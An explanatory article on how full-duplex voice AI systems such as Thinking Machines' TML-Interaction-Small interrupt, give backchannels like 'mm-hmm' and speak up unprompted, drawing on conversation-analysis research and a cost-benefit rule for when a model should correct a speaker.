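# How Thinking Machines' interaction models interrupt, acknowledge and speak up unprompted

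## What Thinking Machines announced, and how a model can talk while its user talks

An interaction model is an AI system that takes in sound, video and text continuously and can speak while it listens. The name comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded in February 2025 by Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, with other former OpenAI researchers. Until 2026, most voice assistants took turns talking with the user. Engineers call a system full-duplex if it can listen and speak at the same time. Such a system can do things that people do all the time in conversation but that assistants mostly could not: interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" while the user keeps talking, and speak up unprompted because of something it has just seen or because four seconds have passed.

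The company announced its first model of this kind, TML-Interaction-Small, on 11 May 2026. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, argues for how people should work with AI, describes the design, and includes demonstration videos and a table of test results. It says that AI developers have mostly tried to build models that work alone for long stretches, but that in most real work people cannot set out everything they want at the start and then walk away. According to the company, people get better results by staying involved and making corrections as the work goes on, and they drop out because the interface gives them no way to take part. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email when the two parties could have met.

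It then lists five capabilities. "Seamless dialog management" means tracking, without a separate component, whether a speaker is thinking, yielding, correcting themselves or inviting a reply. "Verbal and visual interjections" are remarks the model makes when the context calls for them, even if the user is still speaking. "Simultaneous speech" means that the user and model can talk at once, as in live translation. "Time-awareness" is a direct sense of elapsed time, so that a runner could ask how long the last mile took. The fifth capability is doing other work during a conversation. The model can search the web, call other software or create something on the screen while it keeps talking and listening, and it passes longer reasoning to a second model in the background.

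That list has no separate entry for short acknowledgements. Thinking Machines Lab mentions sounds like "mm-hmm" mostly when describing a test of how the model reacts when the *user* makes them, which is a different skill from making them at the right moment.

All of this comes from Thinking Machines, which chose the videos and ran the tests, some of them on benchmarks it had built itself. The company named Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat as earlier full-duplex models, which it described as smaller and aimed more at speed than at intelligence. It claimed that TML-Interaction-Small is the first to be good at both. The model has 276 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 12 billion are active at each step.

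### Why a turn-based assistant cannot cut in

Suppose a user asks an assistant to interrupt whenever they get a fact wrong, then talks for twelve seconds. Three seconds in, they say the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 (it opened in 1889). A turn-based assistant can't correct the date until the user stops talking. Its language model receives audio through a harness of separate components, as The Decoder explained in *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*. One component, the voice activity detector, separates speech from silence and guesses when the user has finished. The harness then passes everything the user said to the model, which can start composing a reply, so the correction comes at least nine seconds late. While the model is talking, it takes in nothing new until it finishes its reply or the harness stops it because the user has spoken. Requests that depend on sight fail for the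 same reason. If a user asks for a count of their push-ups, the assistant may answer "Sure thing!" and then never count any, because it doesn't hear the speech it needs to start another turn.

TML-Interaction-Small has no gatekeeper of this kind, so no component has to declare the user's turn over before the model may speak. It works in micro-turns. It processes 200 milliseconds of input, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this about five times a second for as long as the session lasts. The output for each slice may be speech or silence, and the model must choose silence many times for each remark it makes. Whatever the user and the model did in that slice is added to a single running sequence, which the model uses to produce the next slice. In the Eiffel Tower case, the model receives the end of the wrong date about nine seconds before the user stops talking, and it can begin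 the correction within a slice or two. It also keeps receiving the user's voice while it talks, so an "oh, right" or a "let me finish" can make it stop.

OpenAI's own engineers have since described their older systems in much the same way as Thinking Machines, which had an interest in describing its rivals' products as it did. In *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, Uberti and Malkani describe small turn detectors that could not do their job well. A detector cut the user off if it guessed too soon that they had finished, and made the assistant sluggish if it guessed too late. The much larger language model could not begin until the detector had guessed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* adds that the older systems could mistake a brief pause or a noise in the room for the end of a turn.

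Turn-based assistants often cut people off, but not in response to what the user is saying, because the part of the system that understands the words has not yet received them. A model that is able to interrupt may therefore interrupt less. Speak, which sells language lessons, found in an early evaluation that a full-duplex model from OpenAI gave learners more time to think and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. The figure calls for some caution because it is a customer's result published by OpenAI, which sells the model, in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Still, a drop is what one would expect if most of the earlier interruptions were wrong guesses about whether a silence meant the user had finished.

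The micro-turn design has practical drawbacks. Each slice leaves very little time for computing, so Thinking Machines Lab dropped the large separate networks that many systems use to process sound and images first. Audio enters as a coarse digital record of the energy in each frequency band, and video enters as patches of 40 by 40 pixels. A lightweight layer converts both into the form the main network uses. The Decoder points out that this saves time but could make the model worse at fine visual detail such as written text. That would matter to a user who wants a warning about a bug in code on the screen.

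The model is also awkward to run, because existing software for serving language models has a fixed overhead for each request, and the model needs five small requests a second. The company's engineers therefore keep each session open in the graphics processor's memory and append every new slice to it. An hour of conversation produces about 18,000 slices, and Thinking Machines Lab says that very long sessions still need careful management of what the model keeps. A poor connection makes slices arrive late, which badly degrades the experience. The company's larger models were too slow to run this way in May, so it previewed a smaller one, with "Small" in its name.

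### How people manage it

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson gave the standard account of how people take turns speaking in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). People build their turns out of units (a sentence, a clause, sometimes one word) whose ends listeners can predict. The speaker can change at the end of each unit. If the current speaker has chosen the next one, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to talk. If not, whoever starts first gets the floor, the recognised right to speak. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

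On this account, a person *holds* the floor between those points, and someone who takes it from them before the next one has interrupted. The account also explains why overlap, two people speaking at once, is common, brief and mostly harmless. Two listeners start together, or one starts a syllable before the end of a turn that everybody could hear was ending.

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. Tanya Stivers and colleagues, in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009), measured how long people took to answer yes-or-no questions in recorded conversations in ten languages, including several spoken in small non-industrial communities. The average gap across the ten was about 200 milliseconds, and the averages for individual languages ranged from close to zero in Japanese to a little under half a second in Danish. In all ten languages,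 speakers avoided both long silences and long overlaps.

A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for anyone to hear that a turn has ended, work out an answer and start to say it. In laboratory experiments, people need around 600 milliseconds to begin naming a picture with a single word, and longer to begin a sentence, as Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira report in *Timing in Turn-Taking and Its Implications for Processing Models of Language* (2015). A listener who replies after 200 milliseconds must therefore have started preparing while the other person was still talking. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict what the speaker means, plan a reply early, hold it back, and release it when they hear cues in the wording and intonation that the turn has ended. A detector that waits for silence does none of this, however well it tells speech from noise.

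Working in 200-millisecond micro-turns does not by itself give a model human timing, even though the typical gap between human turns is also 200 milliseconds. If the model waited for one wholly silent micro-turn before replying, its reply could start no sooner than 200 to 400 milliseconds after the user's last sound, depending on where in a micro-turn that sound fell. Computing and network delays would add to that. To match human timing reliably, the model has to anticipate the end of the user's turn, as people do. In its own tests, Thinking Machines Lab measured a delay of 0.40 seconds between the user's turn and the model's, which is twice the human average but not far from the average for Danish.

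### Three questions that separate the behaviours

"Interrupting", "chiming in" and "speaking up" overlap in ordinary use, and coverage of the announcement used them loosely. They differ in whether the user holds the floor when the model makes a sound, whether the model takes the floor, and whether anyone requested the remark.

A model interrupts when it takes the floor from the user. A backchannel is a short signal, such as "mm-hmm", that the model gives while the user holds the floor, without taking it. The two differ only in whether the model takes the floor, so a badly timed or overlong "mm-hmm" can turn into an interruption.

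A proactive interjection is a remark the model starts because of something it heard, saw or timed, not in answer to a turn that just finished. Most happen when nobody is talking, but the definition depends only on the cause, so the same remark can be both a proactive interjection and a model interruption.

| Case | Does the user hold the floor? | Does the model take it? | Was the remark requested? | What it is |
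|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error mid-sentence | Yes | Yes | By a standing instruction, or not at all | Model interruption and proactive interjection |
| "Mm-hmm" | Yes | No | No | Backchannel |
| A remark on the user's posture | Usually not, since they are working in silence | Yes | By a standing instruction, or not at all | Proactive interjection |
| Live translation | Yes | No | Yes, by a standing instruction | Overlap, and none of the three behaviours |
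| A timed reminder | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, by a standing instruction | Proactive interjection, and also a model interruption if the user is talking |

Live translation is the case most likely to mislead, because it is the most conspicuous form of full-duplex speech yet involves no interruption. The two voices overlap almost the whole time, but the model only translates the user's words, and the user keeps the right to go on. A model can also interrupt without any overlap. Someone who says "the capital of Australia is" and then stops to think still holds the floor, so a model that supplies "Canberra" has interrupted them. The first question therefore cannot be whether the user is making noise, and a program that measures only noise will get such cases wrong.

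The third column needs more explanation than a yes or no. A standing instruction is an earlier request that tells the model when to speak later, and more of what the company promised relies on such instructions than the word "proactive" suggests. Thinking Machines Lab gives "interrupt when I say something wrong" and "tell me when I've written a bug in my code" as examples of what turn-based systems cannot do. In both, the model chooses the moment and the wording, but the user has already asked for the interruption and named its subject. A model that remarks on someone's posture when they never mentioned it is exercising a different kind of judgement, and the user has more reason to mind. The company says the model "jumps in as needed depending on the context", which could describe either requested or unrequested interruptions.

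### What had reached users by December 2026

Thinking Machines used the phrase "research preview" in two senses, and some reporters confused them. Its post opens by announcing a research preview and closes by promising to open a *limited* research preview "in the coming months", with a wider release later in 2026. The Decoder's headline said the company was shipping a model, but on 11 May the public got only a description with videos. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only a select number of partners would have the model during the preview phase, which leaves open whether any of them already had it. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the model was being tested and the closed preview was still to come, which fits Thinking Machines' own timetable better.

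Eight days later the company invited outside researchers in by another route. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered several grants of $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting existing models, with applications due by 19 June. It suggested four directions:

- tests of real-time interaction
- safety for systems that must respond to dangerous requests as they happen
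- explanation of complex results through interfaces that a model generates
- ways for people to steer AI agents during long tasks

Under the first of these it asked for "independent, fair evaluations", a fair description of what its own table of results could not supply.

On 4 June Murati discussed the models on stage with the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang and declined to give a release date for anything, as The Next Web reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026). In mid-July the company released Inkling, a large model whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still described the interactive system as something the company had "previewed". Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) followed on 30 July, with another downloadable model. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters with 12 billion active,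 the same as TML-Interaction-Small. The two may share a foundation, but equal size does not establish it, and a model that can reason over audio cannot necessarily talk while listening. In November the company released a successor that accepts images, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presents as a model for coding, vision and office work.

That month the company's website listed "Interaction" among its models, beside the Inkling releases, and linked it to the May announcement. It is therefore unclear whether the promised wider release had happened by early December 2026. It is even harder to tell whether the limited preview had happened, because invited testers bound by confidentiality could try a model for months without the public knowing. The lack of an announcement does not show that the company missed its date or dropped the project.

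OpenAI, a competitor, put a full-duplex voice model called GPT-Live into ChatGPT on 8 July. MacRumors' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation* (2026) describes a model that decides several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and that acknowledges the user with phrases like "mhmm". It could not yet process video. In September OpenAI opened the model to outside developers at five cents a minute. By then, the limits that Thinking Machines had described in May applied to older assistants but no longer to voice AI in general.

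Google introduced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. It can comment on changes in a camera picture or on a screen without waiting for a question. Developers have to switch the feature on, and it is still in a test phase in Google's API, according to Mediasat's *Google представила голосовые ИИ-модели Gemini 4 Live и Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). Aira, which connects blind and partially sighted people with human describers over video, is running a closed test of a prototype alongside those describers. The prototype follows the camera and describes new details aloud as they come into view.

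## Interruption: when cutting in is a fault and when it is help

A speaker can hold the floor for much longer than a sentence. Schegloff (2002), in *Accounts of Conduct in Interaction*, gives the example of children who have learned not to talk while someone else is talking. An adult may still hush them if they mistake a pause in the adult's story for its end and start talking.

Schegloff also distinguishes "overlap", which describes people talking at the same time, from "interruption", which is a complaint about it. A model that takes the floor before its user has finished speaking has interrupted in the plain sense, but the user may or may not have grounds for complaint. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about when people have such grounds with each other.

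### Violation, enthusiasm or neither

In *Sex roles, interruptions, and silences in conversation* (1975), Zimmerman and West treated interruption as a violation of the first speaker's right to continue. They recorded casual conversations around a campus and counted an interruption whenever the second speaker started at a point where the first speaker's turn could not have been ending. If the turn could have been ending, they counted an overlap, which they considered a simple timing error. Men interrupting women accounted for 46 of the 48 interruptions, and Zimmerman and West linked the imbalance to power. In *Women's Place in Everyday Talk* (1977), West and Zimmerman compared these results with talk between parents and children and found a strikingly similar pattern.

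The numbers are small, and 13 of the 48 came from a single conversation. Schegloff reports that a 1990s review of the field upheld little except that men do not interrupt more than women and that not all interruptions disrupt or dominate.

The linguist Deborah Tannen objected to Zimmerman and West's method as well as their conclusion. *Interpreting Interruption in Conversation* (Tannen, 1989) discusses one of their examples, in which a woman is talking about her physics professor while handling a man's notebook. He breaks in with "Don't touch that." He starts in the middle of her sentence, so by their test he has interrupted. Tannen replies that many people would say he had every right to stop her before she disordered his notes.

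Tannen's main evidence is a two-and-a-half-hour dinner conversation in which she took part. The guests from New York, of East European Jewish background, talked over one another without discomfort and took quick overlapping questions as a sign of interest. Tannen calls this a "high-involvement" style. When she asked the same sort of question of David, a sign-language interpreter who favoured longer pauses, he hesitated and answered vaguely. She later played him the tape, and he said the pace had caught him off guard. Tannen concludes that David felt interrupted because his conversational style differed from theirs, although nobody had set out to interrupt him.

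Such styles are relative. Midwesterners leave longer pauses than New Yorkers, but seem like aggressive interrupters to Athabaskan speakers in Alaska, who wait longer still. If Tannen is right, no fixed setting for pauses and overlaps can suit every user of a voice model, because a setting that feels lively to one person will feel pushy to another.

Goldberg (1990), in *Interrupting the discourse on interruptions*, sorts interruptions by how they affect the relationship between the speakers. Some display power by seizing the floor or the topic. Others build rapport by showing that the listener understands and cares. Neutral interruptions do neither; Bangui, Cheung and colleagues list repairs, repeats and clarifications as her examples. A factual correction seems neutral under this scheme if it stops there. If a model gives the right date for the Eiffel Tower and then goes on to discuss the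 exhibition it was built for, it has taken over the user's topic as well as the floor.

In *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), Schegloff, who helped write the 1974 account of turn-taking, set aside the word "interruption" and asked what people do once they find themselves talking at once. Much of the time they do nothing, because nobody minds. For example, a listener may be helping the speaker find a word, or everyone may be congratulating someone together.

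When speakers do compete, they settle it beat by beat, where a beat is roughly a syllable. After the first beat of overlap, each speaker can drop out, carry on as before, or push back by getting louder, raising their pitch, or stretching or repeating a sound. On the next beat, each responds to what the other did. The great majority of overlaps are over by the third beat. Either speaker may give way, so Schegloff rejects the idea that an interrupter simply makes the other person stop. A speaker can also succeed without keeping the floor, by getting the point across and then dropping out.

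These researchers would classify the same moment differently. Zimmerman and West look at where the newcomer starts. Tannen says that an interruption requires one person to start and another to stop, so if the first speaker keeps going, there was no interruption. Schegloff considers neither the start nor the stop a reliable sign. He and Tannen also disagree about the rule that one person speaks at a time. Tannen thinks Americans profess the rule more than they follow it. Schegloff holds that even people who overlap a great deal work to end the overlap, which suggests that the rule governs their behaviour.

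The choice of measure affects how many interruptions are counted. *Measuring Interruption* (Okamoto, Rashotte and Smith-Lovin, 2002) compared a method based on sentence structure with one based on context. A program that applied something like Zimmerman and West's test to thousands of recordings of a voice model would mark every mid-sentence correction as a violation, including those the user had asked for.

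### What "interrupt when I say something wrong" requires

Financial Express described a video from Thinking Machines Lab in which the model cuts in to correct someone who is still talking. A video can show that the model succeeded on that occasion, but correcting a person mid-speech has several parts, and a model can fail at any of them.

Before correcting a user who says that the Eiffel Tower opened in "eighteen ninety-nine", the model has to follow the meaning closely enough to know that the user is asserting the date rather than, say, quoting a mistake in a guidebook. It also needs enough knowledge of the world to judge the date false, and it has to hear the sentence as far as "ninety", the first wrong word.

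Then the model has to predict whether the user will correct the mistake without help. People often do so surprisingly late. In one conversation that Schegloff reproduces, Dorothy says a man won't do what is wanted "twice a week", and Edgerton has already begun to reply when she corrects it to "twice a month". In another, Tony says somebody caught a plane at around three o'clock, and Marsha has begun to respond when he changes it to four, because a third person has just told him. A listener who interrupted at the first wrong word would have corrected two people who were about to correct themselves.

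Thinking Machines says its model tracks whether a speaker is "self-correcting", but none of its published results measures that skill separately. CueSpeak, its in-house test of speaking on a verbal cue, gives credit only for the right content at the right time. As the company describes the test, every example has an expected response, so a model gets no credit for staying silent.

Choosing when to correct a user is a compromise. The linguist Gail Jefferson, whose work Schegloff summarises, found that listeners tend to start speaking near the end of a turn, when the speaker stumbles, or as soon as they recognise what the speaker means. A correction made as soon as the listener recognises the error is clearly connected to it, but is also the most likely of these to sound like an interruption. Waiting for the end of the clause takes perhaps a second longer and gives the user a chance to notice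 the error. If the correction comes three sentences later, a bare "eighteen eighty-nine" will only puzzle them.

The correction should also be short. "Eighteen eighty-nine" is five syllables. People who interrupt often soften it with "excuse me" or "wait a minute", and a model could do the same, but "Sorry to interrupt, but I think" makes it talk over the user for nine more syllables before giving any information. The model should stop talking after it gives the date. If it adds "Were you thinking of the year 1900?", the user has a question to answer and has lost both their turn and their train of thought.

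A voice activity detector can do none of this, because it works only on acoustic signals, as ByteByteGo's *Inside Thinking Machines' Interaction Models* points out. The right date and the wrong one have the same number of syllables, and a user can say both in the same tone and at the same volume, so the detector reports "speech" for each.

Silence is a poor guide too. A detector that relies on it can take a pause for thought as the end of a turn, as Amazon's Alexa does in an exchange reproduced in Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?*, or miss an ending that comes without a pause. Tannen cites a psychotherapy patient, known as Rhoda, who never ended a turn by falling silent. When Rhoda had finished, she repeated herself until the therapist spoke, so a program waiting for silence would have kept waiting after her turn was over.

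A harness around a turn-based model could still allow such interjections, although Thinking Machines says that it "precludes" them. A designer could add a component that reads a running transcript, checks each statement as it arrives and triggers a spoken correction when, for example, a date is wrong. This system would be clumsier than a single model that hears everything, and it might miss what the voice conveys, but its interruptions would no longer depend on sound alone.

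### The price of speaking and the price of silence

A system that detects a false statement still has to decide whether to point it out. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gives a rule for decisions of this kind. It describes LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing.

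Call that probability p. Horvitz assigns a value, *u*, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants:

- value of acting = p × u(act, user wants help) + (1 − p) × u(act, user does not)
- value of holding back = p × u(hold back, user wants help) + (1 − p) × u(hold back, user does not)

The program should act when acting has a higher value than not acting. This is true when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, p* = L ÷ (L + B), where L is the harm unwanted help does and B is the benefit of wanted help. If L is 1 and B is 3, the program should act once it is more than 25% sure that the user wants help. The threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help.

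LookOut's middle option, asking first, suited cases where the probability was neither high nor low. That option is much less appealing in speech, because "May I correct something?" interrupts the speaker just as a correction does. Another of Horvitz's principles, doing less but doing it correctly under uncertainty, applies better to speech. When a date is clearly wrong but the right one is uncertain, the model can say "check that date".

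A stripped-down version of the rule fits spoken corrections. Let c be the chance that the speaker will correct the error unaided, D the cost of letting the error run, and I the cost of interrupting. Silence does harm only if the speaker fails to notice, so its expected cost is (1 − c)D. Interrupting costs I in either case. The model should therefore cut in if

(1 − c)D > I

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 5 and I is 2. If c is 0.4, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is more than 2, so the model should cut in. If c is 0.7, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the model should wait. The two losses are equal at c = 0.6.

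The same mistake can have both values of c at different times. Just after saying "eighteen ninety-nine", the user may well hear the slip, so c might be about 0.7. A second or two later they are well into the next sentence, and 0.4 looks more realistic. A model that works in micro-turns can stay silent in one and still speak in a later one.

D is only the extra harm done by waiting until the user next stops, since the model could always make its correction then. D is close to zero if the user's remark will end in two seconds. It is much larger if the user is rehearsing a twenty-minute talk and building an argument on the wrong date.

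The rule also depends on the model being right about the facts. If q is the chance that the statement is false, the left-hand side becomes q(1 − c)D. With c at 0.4 and q at 0.6, that gives 1.8, so the model should now wait. Even this understates the case for waiting, because being wrongly corrected is worse than being rightly corrected.

Studies of how people judge those who interrupt offer some evidence about I. *Interruptions among equals* (1988) varied who interrupted whom in invented transcripts of two corporate vice-presidents talking. Interrupters did not come across as more powerful. They seemed more successful and driving than the people they interrupted, but less socially acceptable, reliable and companionable. These judgments may depend on who interrupts. Katherine Hilton had people rate audio clips, and male listeners were more likely to find women who interrupted ruder, less friendly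 and less intelligent than men who did, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*. Neither experiment involved a machine, so neither gives a value of I for a voice model.

### Requested and unrequested corrections

A standing instruction lowers I, because the user has agreed to the intrusion in advance. It is also evidence that D is high, since people seldom ask for corrections they do not value. It doesn't change c, because someone who has asked for corrections still notices many of their own slips.

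The model also has to work out which errors the instruction covers. A person rehearsing a history lecture who says "interrupt when I say something wrong" presumably means names and dates, and might be annoyed to be corrected on their French pronunciation. Another of the company's examples, "Correct my mispronunciations as you hear them", leaves much less to guess because it specifies both the kind of error and the timing.

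Without an instruction to interrupt, the model has to infer whether the user wants to be corrected at all. Suppose an uninvited correction carries a penalty of 4, where an invited one carries 2. For the user whose c is 0.4, silence carries a penalty of only 3, so the model should let them finish. A model that hasn't been asked to interrupt should therefore mostly save corrections of ordinary factual errors for the end of the turn.

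### Hard cases

Suppose a user dictating a message says "Let's meet on Thursday, no, Friday," and the model can see from the calendar that the meeting is on Friday. If the model starts to speak at "Thursday," it will talk over the user's own correction, so it should wait a few slices, and stop at once if it has already begun. If the meeting is actually on Thursday, the user has replaced the right day with the wrong one. The model would normally treat the "no" as a reason to keep quiet, but here the correction introduced the error, and the user is unlikely to check it again because they think they have just fixed it.

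Opinions pose a different problem. A user who has asked for corrections might say that nuclear power is too expensive to bother with. The model may have plenty of evidence on the other side, but calling the claim wrong would mean little more than that the evidence is disputed. The correction would also be long, and the user would want to answer it instead of continuing with what they were saying. Cutting in here is much closer to what Goldberg calls a power interruption, and the objection can wait. If the user then says that no country has completed a reactor since 1990, that is a factual error, and the request for corrections covers it.

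A user might say, in the middle of a funny story, that their uncle invented the wheel. The sentence is false but misleads nobody, so D is zero and the model should keep quiet however certain it is of the error. Such jokes are hard to recognise because people deliver deadpan lines in the voice they use for facts. The storyteller also holds the floor until the story ends, including during pauses, so a model that offers its correction in the pause before the punchline ruins the joke even though it doesn't talk over the user.

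Physical danger reverses most of this. A user might be chatting about their weekend while the camera shows a tea towel sliding towards a gas flame. If D is 1,000 and I is still 2, silence has an expected harm of 10 even when the user is 99% likely to notice in time, so the model should speak at once, even in the middle of a word. It should do so even if it is only 30% sure of what it sees, since 0.3 × 10 is still more than 2. It needs no standing instruction to do this. The man with the notebook had a weaker case, yet Tannen thought many people would side with him. But a user who gets five false alarms in one evening may switch the camera off.

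The most awkward case may be a correction that the user requested but now resents. A user rehearsing a talk asks for corrections and welcomes the first two, but by the fifth is answering "yes, yes" and speeding up. The request still stands, but the value of I has risen, perhaps to where it would be if the user had never made the request. The request does not protect the model from complaint because, as Schegloff argues, people can turn almost any conduct into grounds for complaint, and the parties decide the matter case by case.

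The model also can't rely on the user to object. Schegloff finds that people rarely complain openly about interruption in recorded conversation, and are more likely to wince or look away. A model with a camera feed might notice that, but one that only hears would have to go by tone of voice. The sensible response is to stop correcting small errors and, when the user next finishes speaking, ask whether they would like the remaining corrections at the end.

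### When the user interrupts the model

When the user starts talking while the model is speaking, the model should normally stop. The user may be trying to say that the model has misunderstood, and the model can always repeat itself later. This differs from two people talking over each other, who may both keep going and get louder. In Schegloff's account, neither of them has an automatic claim to the floor. LookOut already followed this principle in 1999. It treated "not now" or "go away" as final, and its animated character nodded and disappeared.

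A syllable of ordinary English lasts roughly a fifth of a second, so one micro-turn is about as long as one of Schegloff's beats. A model working at that pace could in principle detect a beat of overlap and stop talking within the next one or two, much as people do. But it also has to distinguish "no, wait" from a laugh or a murmured "mm-hmm", or users will silence it whenever they make those sounds.

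If the model interrupts to correct a date and the user keeps talking, louder, the user has refused the interruption. The model should stop, even if it has only said "eighteen eighty". Those words may have been enough for the user to notice the mistake. If not, the model can give the correction when the user's turn ends, unless the user has corrected the date by then.

The model should sometimes yield even when it has done nothing wrong. In a conversation among students that Schegloff analyses, Mark says that he has a paper to write and must wait until Friday to see the last films. After he has been silent for 0.8 seconds, Karen starts talking about a paper of her own. Mark then adds "in that film class", as though he had never finished, which makes Karen look like the interrupter. Users will often do the same to a voice model that waits for the end of a turn, and the model should let them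 go on.

The model should normally stop talking when the user is speaking, but warnings are an exception. If a tea towel is about to catch fire, the model should keep warning the user even if they are still talking about their weekend. It should stop once the user says "I've seen it" or the towel is out of reach of the flame.

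## Backchannels: what "mm-hmm" does, and what it means from a machine

People listening to a long story usually say "mm-hmm", "yeah" or "right" every few seconds, often while the other person is still talking, and the storyteller carries on. The linguist Victor Yngve named this habit in 1970. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) quotes his description of a "back channel" over which the person with the turn "receives short messages such as 'yes' and 'uh-huh' without relinquishing the turn".

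In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), Schegloff describes how listeners help a speaker talk at length, past many points where someone else could take the floor. A listener who says "uh huh" at one of those points passes up a full turn and shows that they expect the speaker to go on. Schegloff calls such sounds continuers. The listener also passes up the chance to ask "who?" or "what?", which people can do after almost any remark they didn't hear or understand. Schegloff argues that this is why people take "uh huh" as a sign of understanding.

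A listener can use a continuer at the wrong moment. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a man rings a radio phone-in about an earlier caller, a woman worried about the small print in a contract. He describes a judge who got sick of such contracts and declared one void, and the host says "mm-hm", as he has throughout. But the man has apparently reached his point and is waiting for a reaction, so he has to explain that the ruling could help the woman.

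Other short responses react to what the speaker has said. Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, calls these assessments and shows that speakers treat them differently from continuers. In one conversation, Hyla is telling Nancy about a girl of fifteen or sixteen whose mother won't let her wear nail polish or short skirts. Nancy says "uh huh" on the last syllable of "sixteen", and Hyla starts her next clause one syllable later, while Nancy is still speaking. At "skirts" Nancy says "oh wow". Hyla has just remembered something else to say, but she takes a breath that lasts until Nancy has finished. A voice model that says "mm-hmm" slightly late may therefore do little harm, because the user can talk through it, but a late "oh wow" either holds the user up or reacts to the wrong sentence.

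Other equally short sounds can claim a turn to speak. A listener who says "uhm" at the end of someone's sentence and then pauses is signaling that they are about to talk. A listener says "huh?" to get the speaker to repeat or explain something, which, on Schegloff's account, a person saying "uh huh" has chosen not to do. Engineers do not always treat these sounds differently from backchannels. *DuplexGen* (2026) describes a method for making artificial conversations to train voice models, and its instructions for adding backchannels allow "huh?".

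Even a well-placed continuer can disappoint the speaker. Another of Schegloff's callers acts out hailing a taxi, quoting her own shouts, and gets only "mm hm" where she seems to have wanted a laugh. She stops the story to point out that she is waving her arm now, in her living room, and laughs, and then the host laughs too. Schegloff adds that a listener who uses the same sound four or five times in a row can seem to be losing interest.

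### What happens to a story when nobody follows it

Bavelas and her co-authors tested how much speakers depend on listeners' responses, which they divided much as Goodwin had. Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", suit almost any story. Specific responses, such as a wince, a gasp or a phrase that completes the speaker's sentence, fit only one moment in one story.

In the first experiment, one student in each of 39 pairs of strangers told the other about a close call. Most listeners only had to listen, or be ready to summarise or retell the story. Ten instead had to work out how many days remained until Christmas. In the first minute, the attentive listeners gave an average of 13.3 generic and 3.8 specific responses, while those counting days gave 6.1 and 0.3. Raters who could see only the storyteller scored the telling at 3.10 out of 5 with an attentive listener and 2.15 with one who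 was counting. Other raters, who read plot summaries, found no difference in how promising the two groups' stories were.

The storytellers had heard the counters' instructions, though, so they may have stopped trying. In a second experiment, with 24 pairs, the storyteller knew only that the listener would be listening for something. Half the listeners had to count words beginning with "t" and press a hidden button at each one. They watched the speaker intently but could not follow the meaning. Their generic responses fell to about 80% of the normal rate, but their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08. Bavelas and colleagues also counted faults in how the stories ended, such as rambling on or insisting that the danger had been real. Out of a possible 3 faults, the stories averaged 0.4 with an attentive listener and 2.25 with a counter.

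One man, a skilled storyteller, had a listener who was counting while he talked. He described running from a falling tree at his logging job, and how the end of it clipped his foot like a whip. His listener nodded and smiled slightly. The storyteller then said he didn't know how exciting it was, and that they had chuckled about it at lunch. He repeated that there had been no escape route and added that rappelling down trees was fun.

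The experiments do not prove that the missing gasps and winces spoiled the endings. Good listeners improve a story, but they also respond more when the story is good, and Bavelas and colleagues say they had no statistical method for separating the two effects. They also warn against treating generic responses as inferior, since most of the responses from attentive listeners were generic. The pairs sat face to face, so many of the responses were silent.

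Even so, a voice assistant could behave like the people counting "t"s, who took in nearly every word and gave well-timed acknowledgements without following the story. Its users might then give worse explanations without knowing why.

### A timing rule based on pitch

Producing a well-timed "mm-hmm" takes very little machinery. Ward and Tsukahara (2000), in *Prosodic Features which Cue Back-channel Responses in English and Japanese*, argue that speakers of both languages invite backchannels with a stretch of low pitch late in an utterance. Nigel Ward had already turned the idea into a rule that a computer could follow, with thresholds that he gives in *Some Exotic Discourse Markers of Spoken Dialog* (1998). For English, the computer should say "mm-hmm" under these conditions:

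1. The speaker's pitch drops below its 26th percentile, which makes it lower than in about three-quarters of their speech.
2. It stays there for at least 110 milliseconds.
3. The speaker has been talking for at least 700 milliseconds.
4. The computer has not given a backchannel in the past 800 milliseconds.
5. The computer then waits another 700 milliseconds before making the sound.

Suppose a user says "So I rang the landlord about the boiler, and he said he'd come on Friday." Their voice drops below the threshold on "boiler", 1.90 seconds after they started. By 2.01 seconds it has stayed low for 110 milliseconds. The user has been talking for long enough and the computer has not yet made a sound, so it waits until 2.71 seconds and says "mm-hmm". By then the user is in the second half of the sentence. If another dip reaches 110 milliseconds at 2.78 seconds, the computer ignores it, because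 it gave a backchannel only 0.07 seconds earlier.

The rule doesn't depend on the words. The computer would say "mm-hmm" at the same moment if the user had said that the landlord hung up or died. It would also answer "What would you do?" with "mm-hmm" if the user asked at a low enough pitch.

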